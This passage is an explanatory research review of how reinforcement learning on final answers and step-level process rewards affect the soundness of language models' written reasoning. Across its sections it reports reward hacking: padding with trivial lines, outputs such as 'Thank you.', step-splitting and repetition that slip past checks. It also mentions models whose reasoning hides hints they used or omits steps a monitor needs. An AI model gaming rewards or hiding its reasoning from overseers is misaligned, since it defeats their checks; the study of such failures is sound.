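Wen and colleagues were responding to a puzzling result on Pass@K, which is the same measure as Mang and colleagues' Pass@N, with *K* attempts per problem. Training on final answers usually improves a model's first attempt, but Yue and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the original model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. They suggested that the training only makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

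Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for luck. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning), counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge accepts its reasoning. If *d* of *n* attempts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* attempts from *n*. Pass@K has the same formula, but *d* is then the number of right answers. Take the four attempts at the shirt problem from the start of the report, of which two were sound, one was flawed but right, and one was wrong. Pass@2 is 100%, because any two attempts include a right answer. CoT-Pass@2 is 83%, because one of the six possible pairs contains no sound solution.

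One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers. An eight-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution that reached the right answer, judging it three times. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of *K* attempts reaches the right answer. The trained model stayed ahead at every *K* up to 1,024 on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. Training made less difference on two easier sets of problems, and none on a set with many physics questions.

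Some of the untrained model's right answers are hard to attribute to sound reasoning. One problem is to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. The model counted pairs of lines whether or not they could form a rectangle, got 630, halved it and gave the right answer, 315. The answer may have been in its training data, since the problem is from 2024. The 2025 results are better evidence because those problems came out after the model's training data ended.

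Wen and colleagues also ran the training themselves and had the judge read solutions during training. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the beginning. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 training steps, each with 16 updates to the model's parameters. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, right answers increased faster than the share of them with sound reasoning.

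### How much the judge notices

Pass@K can be criticised without relying on a judge. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same general argument and proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the attempts are right. This rules out random guessing, but a model that has memorised the answer would still pass.

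The claim that reasoning improved depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge that Wen and colleagues used and two larger ones. They took 720 solutions with right answers and altered each in several ways. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
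|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the working | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| The answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 25% | 54% |

Changing a number in the working had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges usually detected a wrong final answer, but they were more likely to accept it when the same wrong number ran through the whole solution. They seem to check mainly whether the working and the answer agree. Because CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only on solutions with right answers, it is affected little when a judge accepts wrong answers but greatly when a judge misses faulty working.

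The test may be harsh, since one altered number in a long solution can look like a typo. The judges also rejected many real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the solutions with correct answers from the Qwen2.5 family, which Wen and colleagues studied, and 95% of those from newer models. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore reasonable evidence that crude faults became rarer, but weak evidence about subtler ones. The measure adds little for newer models, where it averaged 4.1 points below Pass@K with 64 attempts, compared with 19.7 points below for the older models.

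*Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a similar pattern, using a newer judge that was calibrated on easier problems. After training, one model's Pass@256 was almost unchanged (90.4% before and 90.8% after), but the share of 50 hard problems with at least one sound solution in 192 attempts rose from 46% to 56%, a difference of five problems. Another trained version scored 46%, the same as before training.

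### Whether the model needs its reasoning

Even a perfect judge of written reasoning could not tell whether the model had used it. Yu and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short. Suppose a model writes *T* tokens of reasoning and then gives the answer *y*. The researchers keep only the first *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it assigns to *y*. The causal importance of the reasoning is

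CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), for *k* from 1 to *T*.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here compares two biased coins with those probabilities of landing heads. In bits, it is 0 if the coins are identical and 1 if one always lands heads and the other always lands tails. Suppose a model gives 25 a probability of 5% during the first half of its reasoning about the shirt, and 95% from then on. The divergence is about 0.71 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the causal importance is about 0.36. If the probability is 95% before the model writes anything and never changes, the causal importance is 0.

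Their other measure, sufficiency, asks whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning, leaving *t*′, and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer with and without the question *q*:

SR = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t*′) = *ŷ*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise.

Here *ŷ* is the answer that GPT-4o-mini reaches. The reasoning "A quarter of 40 is 10, 40 − 10 = 30, then take off 5" is sufficient, but "Apply the two discounts in turn" is not, because the reader has to look up the price and the discounts in the question.

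Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid, so they can disagree with Wen and colleagues' judge about the same solution:

| Reasoning about the shirt | Sound? | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lines that led the model to 25 | Yes | High | 1 |
| The flawed solution, if its lines led the model to 25 | No | High | 1 |
| Correct lines written when the model had already settled on 25 | Yes | Near 0 | 1 |
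| "Apply the two discounts in turn", with 25 already settled | No, incomplete | Near 0 | 0 |

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises, rewarding the model based on its answer. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer.

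The reasoning changed in different ways on different tasks. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes, equations and intersection points. In a task that requires a series of operations on a grid of numbers, it learned to list the operations without carrying them out. A Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, as its entire reasoning.

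The researchers trained the model again with instructions to answer immediately, to find out whether it needed to reason in these tasks. In tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer immediately. It was 18 points more accurate in tasks where at least one measure had ended high. So the model tended to keep useful reasoning and lose reasoning that did not improve its answers.

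Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. They also tended to end high where they had started high. The researchers wondered whether the model was failing at some tasks because it had never learned to write useful reasoning for them, and chose eight tasks in which both measures had ended near zero. Before the usual training, they had the model imitate reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, without training it on the final answers.

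| Expert examples | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger sets of them. So a small amount of process supervision changed what the later rewards for final answers reinforced.

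The researchers also added one of the two measures to the answer reward, with equal weight, which required no expert examples. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so they measured it again after removing paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement.

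But the printed examples show that these measures don't guarantee sensible reasoning. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model rewarded for causal importance wrote two long lists of meaningless numbers and took its answer, 557, from them. The model rewarded for sufficiency wrote that two options each needed 10 swaps, and from this gave −1 as the minimum. Both solutions have more concrete steps than the vague solutions they replaced, but the steps make no sense.

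### Answers that contradict the reasoning

Sometimes a model's written reasoning reaches one answer and the model gives another, a mismatch that can be seen without any special measurement. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which the answer check accepts.

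The model was trained on image questions and tested on 2,500 problems from five collections. A judge model compared the conclusion of its reasoning with its final answer.

| Training | Right answers | Right, but contradicting the reasoning | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer reward plus ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

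With the answer reward, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that contradicted the written reasoning. These made up about 3% of correct answers before training and 12% afterwards. In a typical failure on multiple-choice questions, the model worked out one option and then selected the letter of another. Contradictions also became much more common on open-ended questions, so the lettered format does not fully explain them.

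For the ranking in the last row, a judge reads together all the attempts at a problem that reached the right answer, and orders them by the quality of their reasoning. Suppose it puts A first, B and C equal, and D last. A gets a bonus of 0.5, B and C get nothing extra, and D loses 0.5, so the average reward for a right answer stays at 1. Ranking did better than scoring each attempt separately. It also did better than adding step scores from a PRM, which limited the contradictions but lost almost all of the accuracy gain.

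The judge used to detect contradictions could not see the images. It sometimes reported a contradiction wrongly when the answer options appeared only in the picture, or when a model changed its answer late in a solution. These errors make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain so large a rise during training.

### What changes inside the model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes in the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They studied 13 versions saved during its training on final answers. First-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% in the first version to 61.3% in the last.

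They planted errors in problems the model had solved correctly, for example by adding 3 to a number in an early step, and let the model continue. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the error at a later step. The probes' AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 for this type of error across all 13 versions of the model, a variation within the margin of error. However, a probe could distinguish early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

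Bangera and Gupta's evidence is too narrow to establish their conclusion that training changed the model's output but not its reasoning. A model could learn to choose better methods without changing how it represents a wrong sum, and a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The first saved version of the model comes from step 200, so the study could not detect changes as early as those Wen and colleagues reported in a different model. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, so there may not have been much change to find.

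### Size, task and measure

The findings disagree partly because the two teams measured different things. Wen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning behind right answers was sound, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the answer and whether a reader could follow it. A model's reasoning could have all of these properties or none of them. Neither team applied the other's measures to its own models, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

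The effect of training also depends on the tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is much closer to Wen and colleagues' result, but the example Yu and colleagues print from the end of training contains a serious error. The problem is to find the area of the region between the graphs of |*x*| and 3 − |*x*|, which is a square of area 4.5. The model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. Reasoning can therefore become more detailed, and perhaps more important to the answer, without being correct.

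*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect on written reasoning clearly differed with model size. The researchers used the same kind of training on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The questions concerned probabilities in networks of ten linked causes and effects, which usually have to be calculated by adding up the probabilities of many combinations of unobserved events. All three models attempted this sum before training. Afterwards, the smallest often stated an answer without any calculation, while the two larger ones worked more systematically, handling one or two variables at a time, and made fewer derivation errors. A model judge classified the solutions, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 25 of 30 when looking for errors and on 37 of 40 when identifying the method.

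Lu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model stopped calculating because its calculations rarely succeeded. Suppose that working through a problem gives the right answer 5% of the time and a quick guess gives it 15% of the time. The answer reward then favours guessing. Wen and colleagues' condition still holds, because a sound derivation is right more often than a flawed one, but the model has to start a derivation before it is clear whether it can finish. If a larger model succeeds 40% of the time, the same reward favours working through the problem. But size alone is not enough, since none of the three models learned the proper method for the hardest type of question, which asks what would have happened if something had been different.

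Larger models still had the problem in the other studies. Yu and colleagues found that sufficiency generally improved in a seven-billion-parameter model, but causal importance was still near zero in some tasks. Jia and colleagues found fewer contradictions in a seven-billion-parameter model than in a three-billion one, but training increased them in both. The choice of training questions may matter more than model size. When Jia and colleagues trained the seven-billion model on GSM8K, which has no images, the share of answers that contradicted their reasoning fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. In the matching run on image questions, it rose to 8.2%. They note that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the images may not be the cause.

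### What a step check can establish

A step check can pass valid steps that had no part in producing the answer. This matters when people use the reasoning to predict what the model will do next, because a model that had only remembered the answer 25 could fail when the price in the problem changes to 80. It hardly matters for a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

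Written reasoning can be accurate even when its causal importance is low. A strong model may do an easy sum internally and then write out the same sum. Cutting its reasoning short would not change the answer, which would show that the model did not need the written steps, but those steps would still describe the calculation accurately.

Models now need written steps less often. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026).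 This would make it easier for a model to leave out the steps a checker needs to see.

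## Training a model on step scores

If rewarding final answers lets vague or faulty reasoning through, the obvious remedy is to reward the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing R1, a model it released in January 2025, and gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
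- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people cannot label enough of them.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

Unclear steps and noisy machine-made labels also affect a process reward model (PRM) that only chooses between finished solutions. Reward hacking is mostly a training problem, because a model that is no longer being trained cannot adapt to the scores.

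As an alternative, DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by rewarding only right answers and the correct format. The share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

The account of the process reward model (PRM) experiments is short and gives no figures. It reports that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation. It adds that this result does not mean the approach cannot work.

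### Adding the scores up or taking the lowest

In reinforcement learning, an action usually gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under this rule, a step scored by a PRM gets credit for its own score plus the scores of every later step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identified this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each line of a sound three-line solution to the shirt problem. Suppose it also gives 0.99 to each line that only restates the question, since such lines are almost impossible to get wrong.

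| What the model writes | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Three useful lines | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| The same three lines and seven trivial ones | 9.63 | 0.9 |
| Ten trivial lines and no answer | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| One trivial line and no answer | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding up the step scores gives ten trivial lines a much higher total than three useful ones. Taking the lowest step score instead removes any benefit from padding, because an extra line can never raise a minimum. (Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to choose between solutions, would slightly lower the result for a padded solution.) But text that never attempts anything difficult still does better under the lowest-score method, as the last two rows show.

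Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a flawed nine-step solution from a training run. Its first three steps only planned the work, and the first mistake came at step 5. Summing the scores gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so training made them more likely. Every later step received negative credit. A model trained on many such examples will write plans but never solve the problem. Their alternative gave every step negative credit, with the largest penalty for the first mistake.

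They implement the minimum by multiplying each score *r* by a weight proportional to exp(−*r*/*T*), and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. When *T* is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step. They used *T* = 0.1, so if one step scores 0.2 and two others score 0.9, the first gets 99.8% of the weight.

They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. When the step scores were added together, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the larger mathematics model's average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates when the lowest step score was used instead. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems. For the results in the last column, the model was also rewarded for correct final answers on one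 problem in ten.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Lowest step score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on the answer reward, and it didn't use an answer key. The models that used step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

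The combination did best, but its five-point lead over the answer reward in the last row comes almost entirely from one set of 40 questions, where it got 33 right and the answer-trained model got 24. On the other four sets, all three kinds of training averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B were more evenly spread. Cheng and colleagues report results for the best version saved during each run, which probably makes all the trained models look a little better than they were.

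### Learning to write nothing

Using the lowest score only delayed reward hacking, which eventually appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In one run, the PRM's reward kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

The model had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. This kind of PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mistake, so it gets a high score, as does the single trivial line in the table.

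In another failure, the model put its whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues had tried comparing each attempt with the average score per step in the other attempts, which penalised solutions with more steps. Writing a single step avoided the penalty and left the PRM with no separate steps to check.

An answer check is a good defence against "Thank you.", but it introduces false positives. In a run that combined both rewards and gave the step scores double weight, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer at update 361. The answer check accepted them, and the PRM also failed to catch them because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed by update 365. When the researchers withheld the reward from repetitive solutions, the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

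### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University (2024) proposed redefining a step's score as how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that only restates the question doesn't change that chance, so it scores zero. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie later proved that this measure, called the advantage, is a valid step reward.

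The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues point out that using the chance for the model being trained would give the same update as the answer reward alone, because standard training already takes that chance into account. They used a separate model, the prover, to finish the solution instead. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong.

Suppose the model being trained has a 10% chance of solving a problem before a useful step and a 20% chance after it. Let the prover be the same model with *K* attempts and a perfect checker that picks a correct attempt if there is one. The prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, where *p* is the model's chance of success in one attempt.

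| Prover's attempts | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

With 64 attempts, the prover succeeds from almost any point in a solution, so a useful step scores no higher than one that adds nothing. The two also score the same if the prover always fails. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderate number of attempts worked best, and that even a prover weaker than the model being trained could help.

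They trained verifiers to predict this progress and added the predictions to the answer reward. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with an ORM, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs as rewards had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%.

They wanted the model to get more answers right, rather than to make its steps sounder. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. An incorrect step can therefore get a high score, as in the earlier advantage calculation for the shirt problem.

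### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

The 2026 designs rely on the answer check and give step scores a narrower role. *VeriGate* uses step scores only where the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt at a problem fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about two-thirds of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and after one pass through them it still did so on 39.9%.

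The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks their answers.
2. If at least one answer is right, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If all the answers are wrong, the PRM scores every step. A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same solution.
4. The program subtracts the average credit of all the steps in the group and divides by their spread. Training then makes steps with above-average credit more likely.

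This brings back the sum that Cheng and colleagues blamed for hacking, but only on problems the model cannot yet solve. The researchers prove that raising the credit of every step in the group by the same amount or factor does not change the update. Padding can still increase credit, however. If the PRM scores each step 0.1 too high, the first step of a ten-step solution gains 1 in credit, while the first step of a three-step solution gains only 0.3.

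The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Answer check, with step scores if all attempts fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The gains over the answer check are 3.0 and 1.6 points. The paper's abstract gives them as about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of the relative gain on each set, so getting three AIME questions right instead of two counts as a 50% improvement. A revised version of GRPO that uses no step scores reached 26.6% with the smaller model, achieving more than half of the gain.

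The gate seems to matter. Without it, the smaller model averaged 21.7%, less than with the answer check alone. Adding the answer reward to every step score instead of using the gate did not consistently improve results.

### Penalising from the first error onward

Wrong solutions often begin with correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run and found at least one correct step before the first mistake in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution.

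They also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer when it continued from the correct opening of one of those attempts. The comparison favours the openings, because the model got 32 new attempts from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

Their method uses the PRM only to locate the first mistake in a wrong solution. A right answer scores 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first mistake score 0.5 and everything from the mistake onwards scores 0. The program then subtracts the group's average. For example, the last of the four attempts at the shirt problem from the start of the report might have three lines of equal length, the third of which wrongly gives the shirt's price as 30.

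| Part of an attempt | Answer check | With the sound opening rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| The two sound solutions | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| The flawed solution that reaches 25 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Ends at 30, first two lines | −0.75 | −0.33 |
| Ends at 30, last line | −0.75 | −0.83 |

The penalty now falls mostly on the line that caused the failure. For a model that could already follow instructions, Liu and colleagues also raised negative values for sound openings to zero. The openings then score differently from the other steps even when every attempt fails, so the model can still learn. They prove that, in an idealised tree of *H* steps with few correct paths, training takes at least about 2ᴴ/*H* samples with answer rewards and at most about *H* with their reward. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

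The model still learned to exploit the method by splitting its work into many small steps, which the program recognised by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. If one large step contained a mistake near its end, splitting it moved most of its text into the rewarded opening. The researchers then stopped rewarding the last part of each opening, up to the length of the question, and the number of steps fell substantially.

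Average accuracy on eight sets of problems rose modestly for all three models.

| Model | Answer reward | Average step score mixed in | Sound opening rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Mixing the average step score into the reward was worse than using no step scores. Both methods used the same PRM, so how the scores enter the reward matters a good deal. The trained models also did better when given many attempts. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the eight-billion-parameter model solved 59.9%, compared with 53.3% after answer-only training.

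### Measuring the model's confidence in the answer

In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score steps without a PRM. The right answer is known during training, so a program can insert it after any part of a solution and measure the probability the model gives it. The step score is the change in that probability from one part to the next. The program divides the solution at points where the model was unsure what to write next.

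The credit for part *k* of a solution is *A* + 1.2Δ*C*ₖ, where *A* is the solution's reward minus the group average, and Δ*C*ₖ is the change in probability over that part. Suppose a model gives 25 a probability of 5% before it starts on the shirt problem, then 10%, 60% and 95% after the first, second and third lines of a sound solution. If three of the four attempts in the group are right, *A* is 0.25, and the three lines receive credits of 0.31, 0.85 and 0.67.

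The changes in probability always add up to the total rise, here 0.9. A flawed solution that leads to the same final probability for 25 therefore gets the same total, and the line "40 − 15 = 25" probably gets most of it.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 41.0% to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a seven-billion-parameter one. It also made solutions 11–14% shorter. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a broader range of questions, it raised a third model's score by 1.7 points.

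Training still needed the answer reward. In a separate comparison on MATH, accuracy was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the answer reward alone, and 50.1% with the changes in probability alone.

Wang and colleagues tested their signal against the human step labels in PRM800K, leaving out neutral steps, and report F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80. About 73% of all labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. If the share in their sample was similar and the F1 score measures how well the signal finds correct steps, labelling every step correct would score about 0.84, higher than the reported scores.

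### A comparison on a very small model

None of these designs isolates the effect of granularity, because each changes several things at once. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) came closer by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K with five rewards while keeping the other settings the same.

The step reward comes from a program rather than a PRM. The program compares the calculations in each solution with those in GSM8K's human-written solution, and the reward is the share of steps that match. Solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the human-written one are penalised. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems.

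| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

The 10-point gap between the step reward and the answer reward is about 132 problems, too many for the choice of test questions to explain. But the researchers trained each version only once, so the gap could partly reflect luck in training. Palandye and colleagues attribute the dip at 10% to conflict between the two rewards, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, which is a reason for some caution about the gap.

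They also examined the reasoning on 45 problems of varied difficulty.

| Training | Valid reasoning | Difference in length from the reference | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 3.0 steps | 79% |
| Steps only | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |
| Answer only | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |

According to the abstract, step rewards gave more valid steps and more suitable lengths than answer rewards, but the table shows the opposite. The model trained on step rewards alone was the most accurate but had the least valid reasoning. It tended to write long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Adding a small answer reward nearly tripled the share of valid solutions and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

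These figures are uncertain because, with 45 problems, the difference between 22% and 40% is only eight solutions. Oddly, the model trained to match the reference steps matched fewer of them than the answer-trained model did, so the small sample may not represent its usual behaviour.

The 10-point gap probably does not carry over to larger models. The program gave each model only five attempts per problem. A weak model often fails all five, and then it learns nothing from an answer reward. A stronger model fails less often, so it has less to gain. The seven-billion-parameter model in *VeriGate* solved 92.3% of GSM8K after training on answers alone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the difference between step and answer rewards ranged from −0.3 to +1.8 points.

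The step reward also used a human-written solution to every training problem, which adds information beyond finer feedback on the model's own answers. Most developers do not have such solutions for hard problems. The comparison is fair evidence that matching worked solutions helps a very small model with school arithmetic. It does not show how a learned PRM would affect a large model on problems without worked solutions.

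### Accuracy and sound reasoning

Almost every design raised accuracy, but few researchers tested whether the trained model's reasoning had become sounder. The table compares each design with training that rewards only the final answer.

| Design | Gain in accuracy | Evidence about flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score and some answer rewards | 2.7–5.0 points | None, as the tests measure accuracy |
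| Step scores only if all attempts fail | 1.6–3.0 points | Indirect, from a second PRM |
| Reward for the sound opening | 1.4–1.9 points | None in the main results |
| Change in the model's confidence | 0.6–2.6 points | A test of the signal, not of the trained model |
| Matching steps only, 0.5B model | 10.0 points | More flawed solutions, in a small sample |
| 90% matching steps, 10% answer, 0.5B model | 7.4 points | Fewer flawed solutions, in a small sample |

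The second PRM in *VeriGate* was trained on rollout labels and was not used to train either model. It gave the gated model's solutions an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a model trained only on the product of step scores. The PRM used in training scored the gated model lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.51. This is good evidence that the gate reduced reward hacking. But the comparison leaves out ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't show whether adding step scores to the answer reward made the reasoning sounder. Another limitation is that PRMs trained on rollout labels are poor at finding mistakes.

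Some of the designs are unlikely to remove lucky answers. *VeriGate* and *Save the Good Prefix* never check the steps of a solution that reaches the right answer, so the flawed shirt solution keeps its full reward. *GRPO-VPS* looks at such solutions, but it rewards progress towards the right answer, whether or not the steps are true. A PRM that scores every solution could lower the flawed one's reward, as the rubric reward model did. Cheng and colleagues used such a PRM, but they did not count flawed solutions before and after training.

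Once a model has trained on a step score, a high score is also weak evidence of better reasoning. In *VeriGate*, wrong solutions with high PRM scores had more words and more steps than those with low scores, and overused certain stylistic words. More generally, penalising faults in written reasoning may change a model's writing more than its behaviour.

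## Bias from suggested answers and personal attributes

There is much less evidence that step checking reduces bias than there is about its effects in mathematics. In mathematics, researchers have human labels for hundreds of thousands of steps, and several groups have compared step labels with answer labels. For bias, the evidence comes mainly from one verifier trained on machine labels and one training experiment with invented loan applications. Bias is harder to study partly because decisions about people rarely have a known correct answer. Often nobody knows whether a bank should have approved a particular loan, so a biased decision can look reasonable.

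### Planted bias

Researchers can test for bias by planting one in the prompt and checking whether a model's answers follow it. A well-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes this kind of test, in which text in the prompt suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. Later work on dedicated reasoning models found cases where a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question and then used the hint.

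Checking each step could still catch some biased answers. An argument for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem must contain an error, whether or not someone suggested that answer. But a model influenced by an applicant's personal attributes might justify refusing a loan without making any false statement, so checking its steps might not reveal the bias.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, put a bias in the training data instead. They studied COCONUT, a method that replaces written reasoning steps with hidden states, lists of numbers inside the model that people cannot read. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In one version of the training data, option C was correct about 75% of the time, while the correct answers in the test questions were spread evenly over the four options.

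After training on the altered data, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. With no preference for any letter, the figure would be about 25%, because C is wrong for three-quarters of the questions, each of which has three wrong options. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so anyone checking only accuracy could easily have missed the bias.

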